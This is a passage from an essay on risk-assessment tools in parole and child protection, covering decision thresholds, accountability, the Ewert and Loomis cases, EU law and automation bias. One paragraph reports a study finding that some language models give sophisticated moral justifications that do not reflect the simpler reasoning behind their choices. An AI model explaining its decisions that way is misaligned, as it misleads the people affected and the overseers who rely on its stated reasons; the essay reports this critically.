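Barabas and colleagues argue that a score based on fixed facts, such as a criminal record, can only suggest that a court should not release someone. It gives little idea of what would reduce the risk.

Suppose Paul and another prisoner, Martin, each have a 39 per cent risk if the board releases them without support. With alcohol treatment and weekly supervision, Paul's risk would fall to 10 per cent, but Martin's would fall only to 35. A missed case again counts four times as much as a needless detention. Leaving aside the cost of the treatment, the expected harms are:

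| Decision | Paul | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Release without support | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Release with treatment and supervision | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The board should release Paul with treatment and hold Martin, although a tool would give them the same score.

These figures assume that detention prevents the offence, but detention may only delay it. Barabas and colleagues also cite evidence that prison can make reoffending more likely by weakening family ties and making it harder to find work. In another study they cite, high bail, which often leads to detention before trial, increased reoffending in the long term.

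The threshold should therefore depend on how well detention prevents offences. If holding men like Paul prevented only a quarter of their offences, the board would have to replace M in the formula with M/4. The threshold would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, and the board would release Paul without changing its mind about how bad either mistake is.

Actuarial tools rarely show what would reduce reoffending, because their developers choose items that are associated with it, whether or not they cause it. The SORAG adds points if a man has never married or lived with a partner, but that is no reason to think that marrying in prison would make him less likely to reoffend. To find out what reduces reoffending, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without an intervention, ideally in a randomised trial. Barabas and colleagues want to use machine learning to find possible causes for researchers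 to test, rather than to predict individual crimes. That could improve the options available to a board, but the board would still need a forecast for each option.

### Can experts build the values in beforehand?

Someone could accept that values matter and still want the tool to decide. A panel of experts could agree on the weights and exceptions in advance, and designers could build them into the tool. The tool would then apply the panel's judgement to each case.

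Wallace replies that a delegate in such serious matters needs moral understanding. He borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of an automatic door closer, which is more reliable than a person told to shut the door. But a stiff closer also keeps out children and disabled people who aren't strong enough to push the door open. Wallace wants a delegate who understands the decision, can explain and justify it, and treats the people affected with sensitivity.

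Wallace also describes a real case in which an after-hours child protection worker carried out the regular caseworker's decision to take a newborn from her mother. When the mother demanded an explanation, the worker said that people higher up in the department had given her team the job and that a caseworker would contact the mother on Monday. She then told the mother to say goodbye. Wallace thinks the worker showed no more moral awareness than a machine.

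The example is disturbing, but the delegate was human. She could presumably have understood and justified the removal, and she did neither. The mother needed to talk to somebody who knew the reasons and had the authority to reconsider. A service could provide such a person even if it had used a fixed threshold.

Wallace also replies that a tool cannot be held accountable for what it does, and that every assessment involves competing considerations, so nobody can treat the result as a plain matter of fact. For example, a panel could decide in advance how much a baby's attachment to its mother should count, but it could not know how much this mother had changed.

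He does accept automatic decisions in routine matters. People may get a blood test result or a welfare income assessment sooner if no practitioner has to send the letter. But he thinks a tool should not make a decision that fundamentally affects a patient's wellbeing, such as refusing an organ transplant, unless the patient has agreed to let it.

The best argument for setting thresholds in advance is that it may be fairer. A board member who decides whom to release based on risk is using a threshold, even if it is unwritten. When members use different thresholds, a man with a 39 per cent risk may go home or stay in prison depending on who hears his case. A published threshold would apply to everyone, and the public could debate it before knowing whom it would affect.

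Wallace discusses a similar idea from the philosopher James Moor, who wrote about the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina. Moor suggested that a machine following criteria of need might have done better than officials who were too biased or incompetent to distribute the aid fairly. Wallace would still treat the machine's decisions as advice.

However, a fixed rule will not always do less harm than professional judgement. Manski and Sheshinski compare a rule that treats everyone with the same recorded facts alike to a system in which practitioners can also use what else they know. Practitioners who never made mistakes could not do worse than the rule. Real practitioners do make mistakes, so which system does less harm depends on how often they choose wrongly and how much harm each mistake does.

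Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded facts, and treatment is better for 80 of them while monitoring is better for 20. A rule to treat everyone gives 20 patients the wrong care. Doctors who choose correctly for three quarters of each group give 25 patients the wrong care, so the rule is better if all mistakes are equally bad. But if a needless treatment does three times as much harm as a missed one, the rule causes 60 units of harm (20 × 3), while the doctors cause 35 (20 × 1 for missed treatments, plus 5 × 3 for needless ones).

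A reasonable compromise would be to publish a threshold and let practitioners depart from it when a case involves a value that the threshold doesn't account for. The tool's developers should not choose the threshold alone, because they know how often men with a particular score reoffend but have no special knowledge of how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one assault.

### Could a tool make moral judgements?

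Wallace's argument about delegates depends on tools having no moral understanding. Floridi and Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a moral agent does not need a mind. They call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is moral if it can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Wallace illustrates the idea of a threshold with a robot that lifts patients and has limits on its speed and pressure.

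The SORAG would not qualify as a moral agent, because it cannot change its own rules, but a tool that learned from its cases might. Wallace rejects this definition. He holds that moral agents must be capable of empathy, and that they must choose freely, understand right and wrong, and be sensitive to praise and blame, which requires consciousness. He also thinks intentions matter. A person who hides an important email on purpose has done something wrong, while a spam filter that misplaces it has malfunctioned.

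Wallace is right that we judge the person differently, but Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility, so they can call the filter's action bad without blaming the filter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "moral agent" should mean.

The definition also does not settle whether a tool's moral advice is good, since a tool without consciousness might still weigh competing values better than many people do. Wallace himself thinks programs such as MedEthEx can help as long as the practitioner makes the final judgement. MedEthEx is an experimental program that learned from medical ethicists' judgements about earlier cases. It weighs three duties: avoiding harm, improving the patient's health and respecting the patient's choices. A doctor answers questions about a case, and the program suggests what to do. It has also identified a rule that the ethicists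 had been using without stating it.

Language models can now give moral advice about almost any case. Researchers distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant facts. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason may fail in an unfamiliar case. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues argued that current tests do not establish competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham calls competence a critical question to answer before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs for transplant.

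The tests may leave out some of what makes real cases difficult. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for relying on ready-made cases that highlight the moral issues, and for not properly testing whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Ebony's case was difficult partly because the caseworkers had to realise that seeing her sisters was not enough. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also doubt that existing tests measure the moral reasoning needed in real use.

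Models seem to be good at listing what matters in a dilemma. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores models' answers to dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers, and strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the criteria partly explained the low scores. They asked models to write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and the criteria from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. They then used language models to rewrite the 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria that were too specific under the test's own rules. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

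But the revised test may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored slightly higher than the much more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro. Listing the considerations in the newborn's case is also easier than deciding which should prevail.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of weighing by asking five models which of two wrongs was worse, using every pairing of seven moral principles. If a model treats physical harm as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should also treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty. If it treats disloyalty as worse than physical harm instead, no ranking of values can explain its choices.

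The researchers repeated the test at six levels of severity and with the two options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the sets. In only eight sets did the model give every choice that fitted the ranking a probability of at least 90 per cent. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging hid these problems and made four of the five models appear to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong.

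Random choices would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets (7!/2²¹ ≈ 0.0024), so the models showed some consistency. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest and produced six of the eight decisive sets. The researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning, and newer models that reason before answering may do better. The order of the options can affect people's moral judgements too, but a prisoner would still have good reason to object if his release depended on which option came first in a prompt.

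Irrelevant emotional details can also affect models. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which these details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Prison and child protection files are full of such details.

A model can easily produce the kind of explanation Wallace wants from a delegate, but the explanation may not match the decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected simpler reasoning. The service could therefore give a mother a moving explanation for removing her baby that had little to do with the actual decision. If the service had used a published threshold, she could at least check the rule and dispute the facts.

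Some people would deny that better test results could ever establish moral competence. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But a parole board could still use a model to find considerations it had overlooked, just as a doctor could use MedEthEx.

Even a perfectly consistent model might have the wrong priorities. Wasson and colleagues do not say which ranking a model should have. They suggest that a single ranking may suit high-stakes work governed by a protocol, whereas Haas and colleagues think models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. A parole service that wanted a single ranking would have to choose one, and its members might disagree about the choice as much as they disagree about Paul.

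## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

Whatever values a parole board or child protection service puts first, somebody has to defend its decisions to the people they affect. Wallace thinks a tool could never do this, however accurate. He argues that people whose liberty or family is at stake should have a decision-maker who can give reasons, listen to a reply and accept blame.

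### What the person affected can expect

The after-hours worker who took the newborn from her mother told the mother that she would have a lawyer for court and that there would be an investigation. But the only reason the worker gave for the removal was that people higher up had given her team the job. Wallace thinks the worker should have given a moral account of her own part in the removal, even though somebody else had made the decision.

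When a decision harms someone, Wallace thinks that person can expect an acknowledgement of the harm, an honest explanation, and action to stop it happening again. Engineers can prevent a repetition by correcting a faulty tool, but this does little for the person already harmed. Wallace imagines a wrongdoer who compensates a victim fully but anonymously. The victim is no worse off financially, but nobody has admitted doing wrong.

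Avoiding a harm matters more than being able to blame someone for it. Suppose a service would wrongly remove 20 babies a year if it relied on a tool's forecasts, and 60 if it relied on its caseworkers' forecasts. Few parents would accept three times the risk of losing a child so that they could blame a caseworker for the forecast. If the service used the tool, a caseworker could still explain and answer for each decision based on its forecasts.

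The chance to reply matters more, because a reply can change the decision. Suppose the parole board refuses to release Paul and gives his SORAG score as the reason. He says the burglary in his file was his brother's. If he is right, his score falls from 8 to 6, but he stays in the same band. He also says his sister has offered him a room and his mother is ill. The SORAG has no item for either, so someone with the authority to change the decision has to consider whether they matter.

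### Developers, buyers and users

It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake in a tool. The Children's Research Center in the United States developed Structured Decision Making, then customised it for Queensland under the direction of the state's child protection service. Wallace wants developers and buyers to record who made each design decision when it is made, because it may be impossible to work out later.

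These decisions can affect whether someone is prosecuted. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, describe the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police in England built with Cambridge University researchers. HART used 34 facts to predict whether someone under arrest would commit a violent offence, a less serious offence or no offence within two years. Only people in the middle category could join a four-month programme that let them avoid prosecution and a criminal record. A custody officer might have had to tell a man that he could not join, even though the officer had not chosen the facts or the eligibility rule.

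Yeung and Harkens argue that developers make choices with legal consequences while treating them as purely technical. For example, HART's forecasts were supposed to measure "offender dangerousness", although the people it assessed had only been arrested and might have been innocent. Secrecy makes such choices harder to challenge. London's police kept a database of suspected gang members, the Gangs Matrix, and rated each person on it red, amber or green for risk of violence. The police did not publish the scoring model or the data behind it, so a young man with a red rating could not know what to dispute.

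One solution is to hold people responsible for the mistakes they were in a position to prevent. In Paul's case:

- the SORAG's developers would answer for the items, the points and the table of reoffending rates;
- the prison service would answer for choosing the tool and for checking that it works on local prisoners;
- the assessor would answer for reading Paul's file correctly;
- the parole board would answer for the decision and for how it dealt with his reply.

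### Can an institution answer instead?

The law treats a company as separate from its members, so it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. Wallace considers a similar legal status for advanced machines. He accepts that it might simplify claims for compensation, but thinks it would not provide moral accountability. A company can pay damages without anybody apologising, and people still want to know which directors were at fault.

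This is a good objection to holding the tool itself responsible, but a weaker one to holding a child protection department responsible. A department can reopen a case, pay compensation and change its rules, and it will still exist after a caseworker has left. Ebony's caseworkers and their manager made mistakes, but they could not have given the department enough staff to investigate every report. An inquiry that blamed only individuals would not have addressed the staff shortage.

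A department still needs people to speak for it. The department in the newborn's case could have had someone on duty that night with the authority to reconsider the removal.

Requiring a signature is an easier way to make somebody responsible. Wallace cites research on Structured Decision Making in Queensland in which one practitioner said that colleagues believed the tool absolved them of responsibility. This practitioner thought that requiring team leaders to sign off on everything made the problem worse.

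If a manager signs 60 assessments in an afternoon, sees only the risk category for each, and needs a director's permission to change one, the manager can be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance of preventing. For the signature to be useful, the manager needs access to the file, time to read it and the authority to disagree. That authority could be limited to errors in the facts, a tool that does not suit the person, and considerations that the score leaves out, since practitioners usually make forecasts worse when they override them.

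An organisation can check whether the people who sign assessments review them by counting how often they change something. A manager who has signed 5,000 assessments and never sent one back is probably not checking them.

### The right to be judged as an individual

People also object to being judged as members of a class. Wallace compares risk assessment tools to "personalised" online services, which a company adapts to a type of customer. An "individualised" service is worked out by the company and the customer together. He thinks a practitioner can offer an individualised service, while a tool can offer only a personalised one.

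The strongest reply is that practitioners generalise too. A caseworker who feels reassured because a mother has finished an anger management course is relying on what such courses have done for other parents. Without that generalisation, the course would be no evidence of how this mother will behave. The caseworker's generalisations may come from a few memorable families, while a formula's are at least written down, so researchers can test them and clients can dispute them.

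Judging Paul as an individual therefore still involves comparing him with other people. But the board can also look at facts the form leaves out, listen to his explanation, and consider how each decision would affect him.

Paul may also object to getting three points because his parents separated when he was nine. Even if this item predicts reoffending well, it may seem unfair to keep him in prison partly because of something his parents did and he could not control. A more accurate tool would not remove this objection, and a psychologist might hold the separation against him without saying so. If it is unfair to use, both the formula's designers and the psychologist should leave it out.

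### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert's challenge to the SORAG and four other tools reached Canada's highest court. Ewert belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he complained to the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons. According to his own account, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, he had read the manual for an older tool, which warned staff not to use it on Aboriginal offenders. He wanted to know why the service was using other tools on them without a similar warning.

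Besides the SORAG, Ewert challenged the VRAG, the Psychopathy Checklist, the Static-99 and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which staff use in connection with treatment. Developers had built and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had used results from some of them when it set his security level, refused him escorted absences from prison, and decided whether to recommend parole.

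Two researchers involved in earlier disputes about actuarial tools testified at the trial. Stephen Hart, who had argued that such tools provide almost no information about individuals, appeared for Ewert. Marnie Rice, one of the SORAG's developers, appeared for the government and said the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The judge preferred Hart's evidence. Hart thought the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate or very serious.

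The trial judge ruled for Ewert in 2015. An appeal court reversed this in 2016 because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada decided by seven to two that the prison service had broken the law. Canadian legislation requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The majority held that this duty covers test results, and that Ewert did not have to prove the tools inaccurate. The service had known about the concerns since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although it was feasible. It had investigated some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

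The majority also relied on a rule that prison policies must respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. It held that the prison service could not assume that treating everyone identically would be fair. Indigenous prisoners might face harsher conditions and lose chances of parole if the tools overestimated their risk, and the public would be in danger if the tools underestimated it. The government had defended the tools as objective and open to scientific validation, which the court considered a further reason to validate them.

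The court said that to keep using the tools, the service would at least have to research whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop altogether.

The ruling was narrow. The court only declared that the service had broken its duty, and did not ban the tools or cancel any decision about Ewert. It did not find that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, and all nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under Canada's constitutional charter of rights. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records of the scores, and that Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead.

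The majority was right not to require Ewert, the prisoner, to prove bias. The prison service, unlike him, could follow thousands of released men to find out how well the SORAG worked.

### What the research would have to show

It would not be enough to show that Indigenous men with higher scores reoffend more often than those with lower scores. In this invented example, the tool's developers took its percentages from the non-Indigenous men:

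| Score | Non-Indigenous men who reoffended | Indigenous men who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% |
| High | 50% | 30% |

The tool ranks people within each group in the right order, but a board that put an Indigenous man's risk at 50 per cent because of his high score would greatly overestimate it. A board could also underestimate risk. Researchers would have to be careful about how they measure reoffending too, because most studies count arrests or convictions. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded reoffending will be too high compared with the other group's.

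A tool could predict reoffending accurately and still be unfair, because it could count the effects of past injustice against a prisoner. In *Ewert v. Canada*, Hill and Wolfe (2020) point out that these tools rely heavily on criminal history, schooling, employment and other facts about a person's past. They argue that colonialism and the residential schools, which separated Indigenous children from their families, still affect many of these facts. Indigenous people made up about 4 per cent of Canadian adults but 28 per cent of men admitted to adult custody in 2016–17. The SARAT could be unfair in the same way.

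### What has happened since the ruling

Before the ruling, Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* had reported some evidence that predictions were less accurate for Indigenous offenders, and that nobody knew why. It still recommended objective, structured methods as one of the best protections against bias. The department later responded to the case by publishing a study of tools for Indigenous people with sexual offences. The department's *Research Summary* of that study still lists validation with Indigenous peoples as a research priority.

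The prison service has published more about another tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps staff choose a new prisoner's security level. In 2022, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 4—Systemic Barriers* found that nobody had validated the scale since 2012. Staff were placing Indigenous and Black offenders at higher security levels on admission at twice the average rate of other offenders. The government accepted the auditor's recommendations. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the service was working with outside experts to examine the scale and developing a classification process informed by Indigenous people.

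In 2024, the Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* concluded that the scale still had predictive validity for Indigenous men entering prison. But this scale was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case, so the result does not answer the court's question about the SORAG.

Since the ruling, the prison ombudsman has returned to risk assessment in the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), and recommended that the service communicate its research progress effectively. The service responded with the *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), a summary of its main research projects.

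The Supreme Court did not order the service to stop using the disputed tools. Ewert writes that, according to lawyers, the service was still using the tools on some of their Indigenous clients after the ruling, and he calls this contempt of a Supreme Court order. Continued use without the research would breach the duty the court described, but a prisoner would have to go back to court to stop it.

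### Ewert's argument about groups

Ewert also objects to inferring anything about one person from a group. He imagines 100 prisoners, 75 of whom will commit violence after release. If the service holds all 100 as high risk, it detains 25 people who would not have been violent. He calls this reasoning the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a group is true of each member.

The board would commit this fallacy if it concluded that every one of the 100 would reoffend. But it can detain them all without believing that, if it thinks a 75 per cent risk is high enough to justify detention. As in the statistical dispute about individuals, the board cannot decide from the mathematics alone whether to act on the estimate. Ewert's real grievance is that 25 men lose their freedom because of what the other 75 would do. This is a serious objection to preventive detention by any method,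 since a psychologist who could not tell the two groups apart would also detain all 100.

At the trial, Hart cited the same fallacy to make a different point, that research on a mixed population may not apply to every group within it. Researchers can test this by checking the tool separately on Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert's scores show why the details of a tool matter. On his first Psychopathy Checklist assessment, he was in the 100th percentile on the part covering personality and emotional traits, such as superficial charm, but only the 51st on the part covering lifestyle and antisocial behaviour. A 2013 study by Mark Olver and colleagues found that the antisocial part predicted reoffending and the personality part did not. This was true of both Indigenous and non-Indigenous offenders, which suggests a problem with using the personality part to predict anyone's reoffending. The SORAG uses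 the whole checklist, but its developers kept only the antisocial part in the VRAG-R.

Ewert wants recognised Elders from traditional communities to assess Indigenous prisoners instead. He mentions a study, which the government acknowledged at the trial, in which only 2 per cent of prisoners who followed their Elders' teachings reoffended. This is encouraging, but men who choose to follow the teachings may already be less likely to reoffend. Elders could tell a board things about a man's life and community that forms don't record. If they also predicted reoffending, somebody would need to test their predictions, as the court wanted the service to test its tools.

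### *Loomis* and American sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered whether a judge could use COMPAS, a commercial tool, when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that he could not check the tool's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

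The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers entered about him and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

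Reports that include COMPAS scores must now warn Wisconsin judges that the method is secret, that the scores come from group data, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about minority defendants. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but still doesn't know how wrong the score might be. Secrecy is also avoidable. The SORAG's developers published its points, so Paul can check his score line by line and find a mistake.

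### European rules

European law gives people some protection against decisions made without human involvement. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may not rely solely on automated processing for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A separate directive covers the police and other criminal justice authorities. It allows such decisions only if legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

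An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a child protection tool's score could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always followed it.

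Courts can also rule against a whole system. Yeung and Harkens describe SyRI, a Dutch tool that combined government records to flag people for investigation of possible welfare fraud. A court in The Hague declared it unlawful in 2020.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. Other AI systems that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are generally "high-risk", which means they are legal but subject to extra duties.

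One of these duties is human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager who signs 60 assessments but has no authority to change any of them would not meet this standard.

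These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many older tools will probably remain outside the Act, because it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers how to produce its output. An assessor who adds up Paul's SORAG points on paper is not using an AI system, even if the total helps to keep Paul in prison.

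## What reliance on a tool does to practitioners' judgement

The law can give practitioners the authority to reject a tool's result, but it can't ensure that they use that authority. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's decisions. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats such failures as a problem of both responsibility and bad screen design.

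Caseworkers have more than ten seconds, but they may not have much time for each family. When Ebony's case moved to a new office, managers gave it to a caseworker who already had 60 others. A caseworker with that many cases may accept a tool's result without much thought, even if it is officially only advice.

### Moral buffering

Moral buffering is the weakened sense of responsibility that the SARAT's safeguards are meant to prevent. Cummings wrote about it mainly out of concern over weapons fired from far away. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the person, but only 35 per cent refused when they could not.

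She also gives the example of APACHE, a system hospitals use to help judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation. But if its recommendations have usually been right, overworked staff might start following them by default, and a doctor could then feel that the computer had decided to turn off a patient's life support.

Wallace thinks the same thing can happen in child protection, although caseworkers usually meet the people they assess. Suppose a caseworker visits a family in which the father has been violent. Her form has questions about violence, drinking and earlier reports, so she spends the visit on those and doesn't ask whether the children's grandmother could look after them, because the form has no place for the answer. Wallace points out that the risk calculation in Structured Decision Making left out strengths such as family cohesion.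 He also quotes a health practitioner who might overlook immunisations or housing forms and concentrate on heart disease because that is "what the computer is flashing up at you".

Helen's visit then becomes a set of entries in a database. The record shows that the father has been violent, but not when or why, or what has changed since. A colleague who opens it a year later may reach the same conclusion as Helen even if the father has moved out. An old score would also leave out the effect of any help a person has had since. Wallace cites a study in which violent offenders were 30 per cent less likely to reoffend if they had help preparing for release and support afterwards.

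The tool's result also looks like a measurement, although it depends on a moral judgement about how much danger justifies interfering in a family. When New South Wales raised its threshold for intervention from a risk of harm to a risk of significant harm, some families no longer counted as "at risk", although nothing about them had changed. If Helen sees only a category and one recommended action, she may not notice that there is a moral choice to make.

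Finally, she has to think about blame. If a child gets hurt after she follows the tool, her department can say that it used the best available method, but if she departed from it, she will have to explain to an inquiry why she thought she knew better. Wallace argues that following the tool can then come to seem morally right as well as safe. But fear of blame does not always make staff follow the tool. In Ontario and northern England, practitioners often departed from a score to give someone a higher risk level.

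It is plausible that practitioners feel less responsible for their decisions when they rely on a tool, but there is little direct evidence for this. Cummings cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Those interviews do not show that a caseworker with a risk score feels less responsible for a child.

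People also avoid responsibility when no tool is involved. The worker who took the newborn from her mother blamed people higher up in the department. Wallace himself cites a Scottish review of child deaths in which some practitioners and managers failed to act on information they had, although no tool had influenced the decision. He claims only that tools make an existing danger worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar practitioners working with and without a tool.

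### Automation bias and loss of skill

Moral buffering is easy to confuse with automation bias and loss of skill. Suppose Helen sees bruises on a child whose family has a low score. If she assumes the score must be right and asks no questions, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. If she believes the child is in danger but closes the case because the decision no longer feels like hers, that is moral buffering. If years of relying on scores have left her unable to recognise a suspicious bruise, she has lost a skill.

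Helen needs more training if she can't recognise the bruise. If she recognises it but thinks the decision belongs to somebody else, training won't help much, and she needs a stronger sense of responsibility.

The best-known evidence of automation bias comes from the laboratory. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings describes, participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task and were given instructions by an automated aid. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect instructions, although they could have checked them against other information that contradicted the aid. People can also fail to act because the system hasn't prompted them.

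A practitioner on a home visit has much more to go on than someone doing a simple gauge task. Screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow their tool when a fault had produced a wrong score. Agreeing with an accurate tool is usually sensible, so it's also important to look at cases where the tool is wrong. A caseworker who accepts 95 results out of 100 may be biased towards the tool, or may have found that most of the results were right.

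### Structured Decision Making in Queensland

Gillingham carried out ethnographic research on how child protection practitioners in Queensland used four Structured Decision Making tools when they took in and investigated reports. The practitioners did not use the tools as their designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

Wallace quotes one practitioner who worried that the tools took responsibility away from colleagues, and who summed up their attitude as "the tools made me do it". Another felt lucky to have leaders who had taught her to use the tools while trusting her own judgement. She kept reading and asking questions because she knew how little experience she had. A third thought she had only three options: give up on ethical practice and follow the procedures, try to maintain good standards while challenging the procedures, or leave, as many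 colleagues had.

Supervision seems to have made a difference, since staff in the same department could learn very different habits. But the remark about the tools was one practitioner's opinion of other people, so it can't show how many of them felt that way.

Gillingham (2014) later reported that practitioners did not use one of the tools, the Family Risk Evaluation, to help them decide. To them it was "just another form to fill in". This seems to conflict with the complaint that the tools made people do things. Different staff may have behaved differently, or treated the four tools differently. Practitioners could also show moral buffering without automation bias, by deciding first, filling in the form afterwards, and then using it as an excuse if something goes wrong.

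The title of another paper from the research, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), asks whether services are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". New practitioners are probably most at risk, because someone who learns the job from a form may never develop the skills an experienced colleague could lose. But ethnographic research is better at describing how people work than at measuring how much skill they have lost or showing whether heavy workloads would have had the same effect.

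Tools that work badly can also take caseworkers' time away from families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that problems with algorithms made decisions inconsistent and unreliable, and that caseworkers had to do extra work to repair the disruption.

Queensland still uses parts of Structured Decision Making. The Queensland Government's *Structured Decision Making* (2024), a policy in operation since April 2025, lists forms for assessing a child's safety and the strengths and needs of parents and children, but does not list the Family Risk Evaluation.

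### How social workers combine a score with intuition

A more recent study suggests practitioners may be more likely to ignore a tool than to follow it. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools. One was a British dashboard that used fixed rules to raise warnings. The other two used artificial intelligence and drew on case notes as well as other records.

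Nine of the 13 combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, a practice Snow calls "artificing". Five said the advice made no difference to their decisions, and one deferred to it. Two people fell into more than one group.

Snow also asked the practitioners how they would handle some invented cases. In one, a tool rated a boy as low risk apart from some concern about school attendance. The week before, staff had closed an almost identical case in which the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious with the boy because of the earlier case. Snow counted this as bias, although she could not rule out that they were learning from experience. Seven of the nine who combined the tool's advice with their own judgement showed some sign of bias.

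The one person who deferred to the tool did so in an invented case, where it raised five warnings about a child who had seemed fine when they met. She would have investigated immediately. As Snow points out, this may have been ordinary caution. Closing a case because of a low score, despite serious worries, would have been better evidence of automation bias, but none of the 13 described doing that.

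Some of those who ignored their tool thought it could not use written observations, but both AI tools used case notes. Others had bad experiences. One practitioner went to a school to discuss a child whom an out-of-date dashboard had flagged, and learned that the child had died. A colleague with the same dashboard sent the names of flagged children to partner organisations two weeks before meetings so that the organisations could collect current information.

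The study is small, and people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately. Five of the 13 had not started using their tool, and the others had used theirs for less than a year. Some had instructions not to base decisions on the tool alone. One feared that staff would eventually trust it completely and "stop speaking to people". But Snow also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which 39 per cent of practitioners did not refer cases for further assessment when the tool required it. At least in these services, the tools had not replaced practitioners' judgement.

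None of this shows that the practitioners were using their judgement well. Snow acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that combining the tool with human judgement gave the best results for children.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

Loss of skill is easier to measure in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. If doctors sometimes work without the system, researchers can check whether they still find as many adenomas.

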